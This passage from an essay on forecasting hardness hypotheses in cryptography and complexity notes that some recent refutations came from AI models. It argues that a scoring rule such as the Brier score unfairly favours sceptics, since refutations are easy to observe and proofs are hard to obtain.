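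These lessons rest on very few cases. The four hypotheses that failed in October 2026 are only two separate cases, both settled by AI models. In hindsight, it is also easy to notice Petit's warning and forget the many attacks on variants of other systems that never led to attacks on the systems themselves.

The way such hypotheses get settled also favours the sceptics. One algorithm can refute a claim that a problem is hard, but proving the claim may take a theorem as difficult as P ≠ NP. Suppose that nine out of ten such hypotheses are true. An algorithm eventually refutes the false one while the other nine stay open, so someone who correctly gave each a 90 per cent chance of being true has only one settled forecast, with a Brier score of 0.81.
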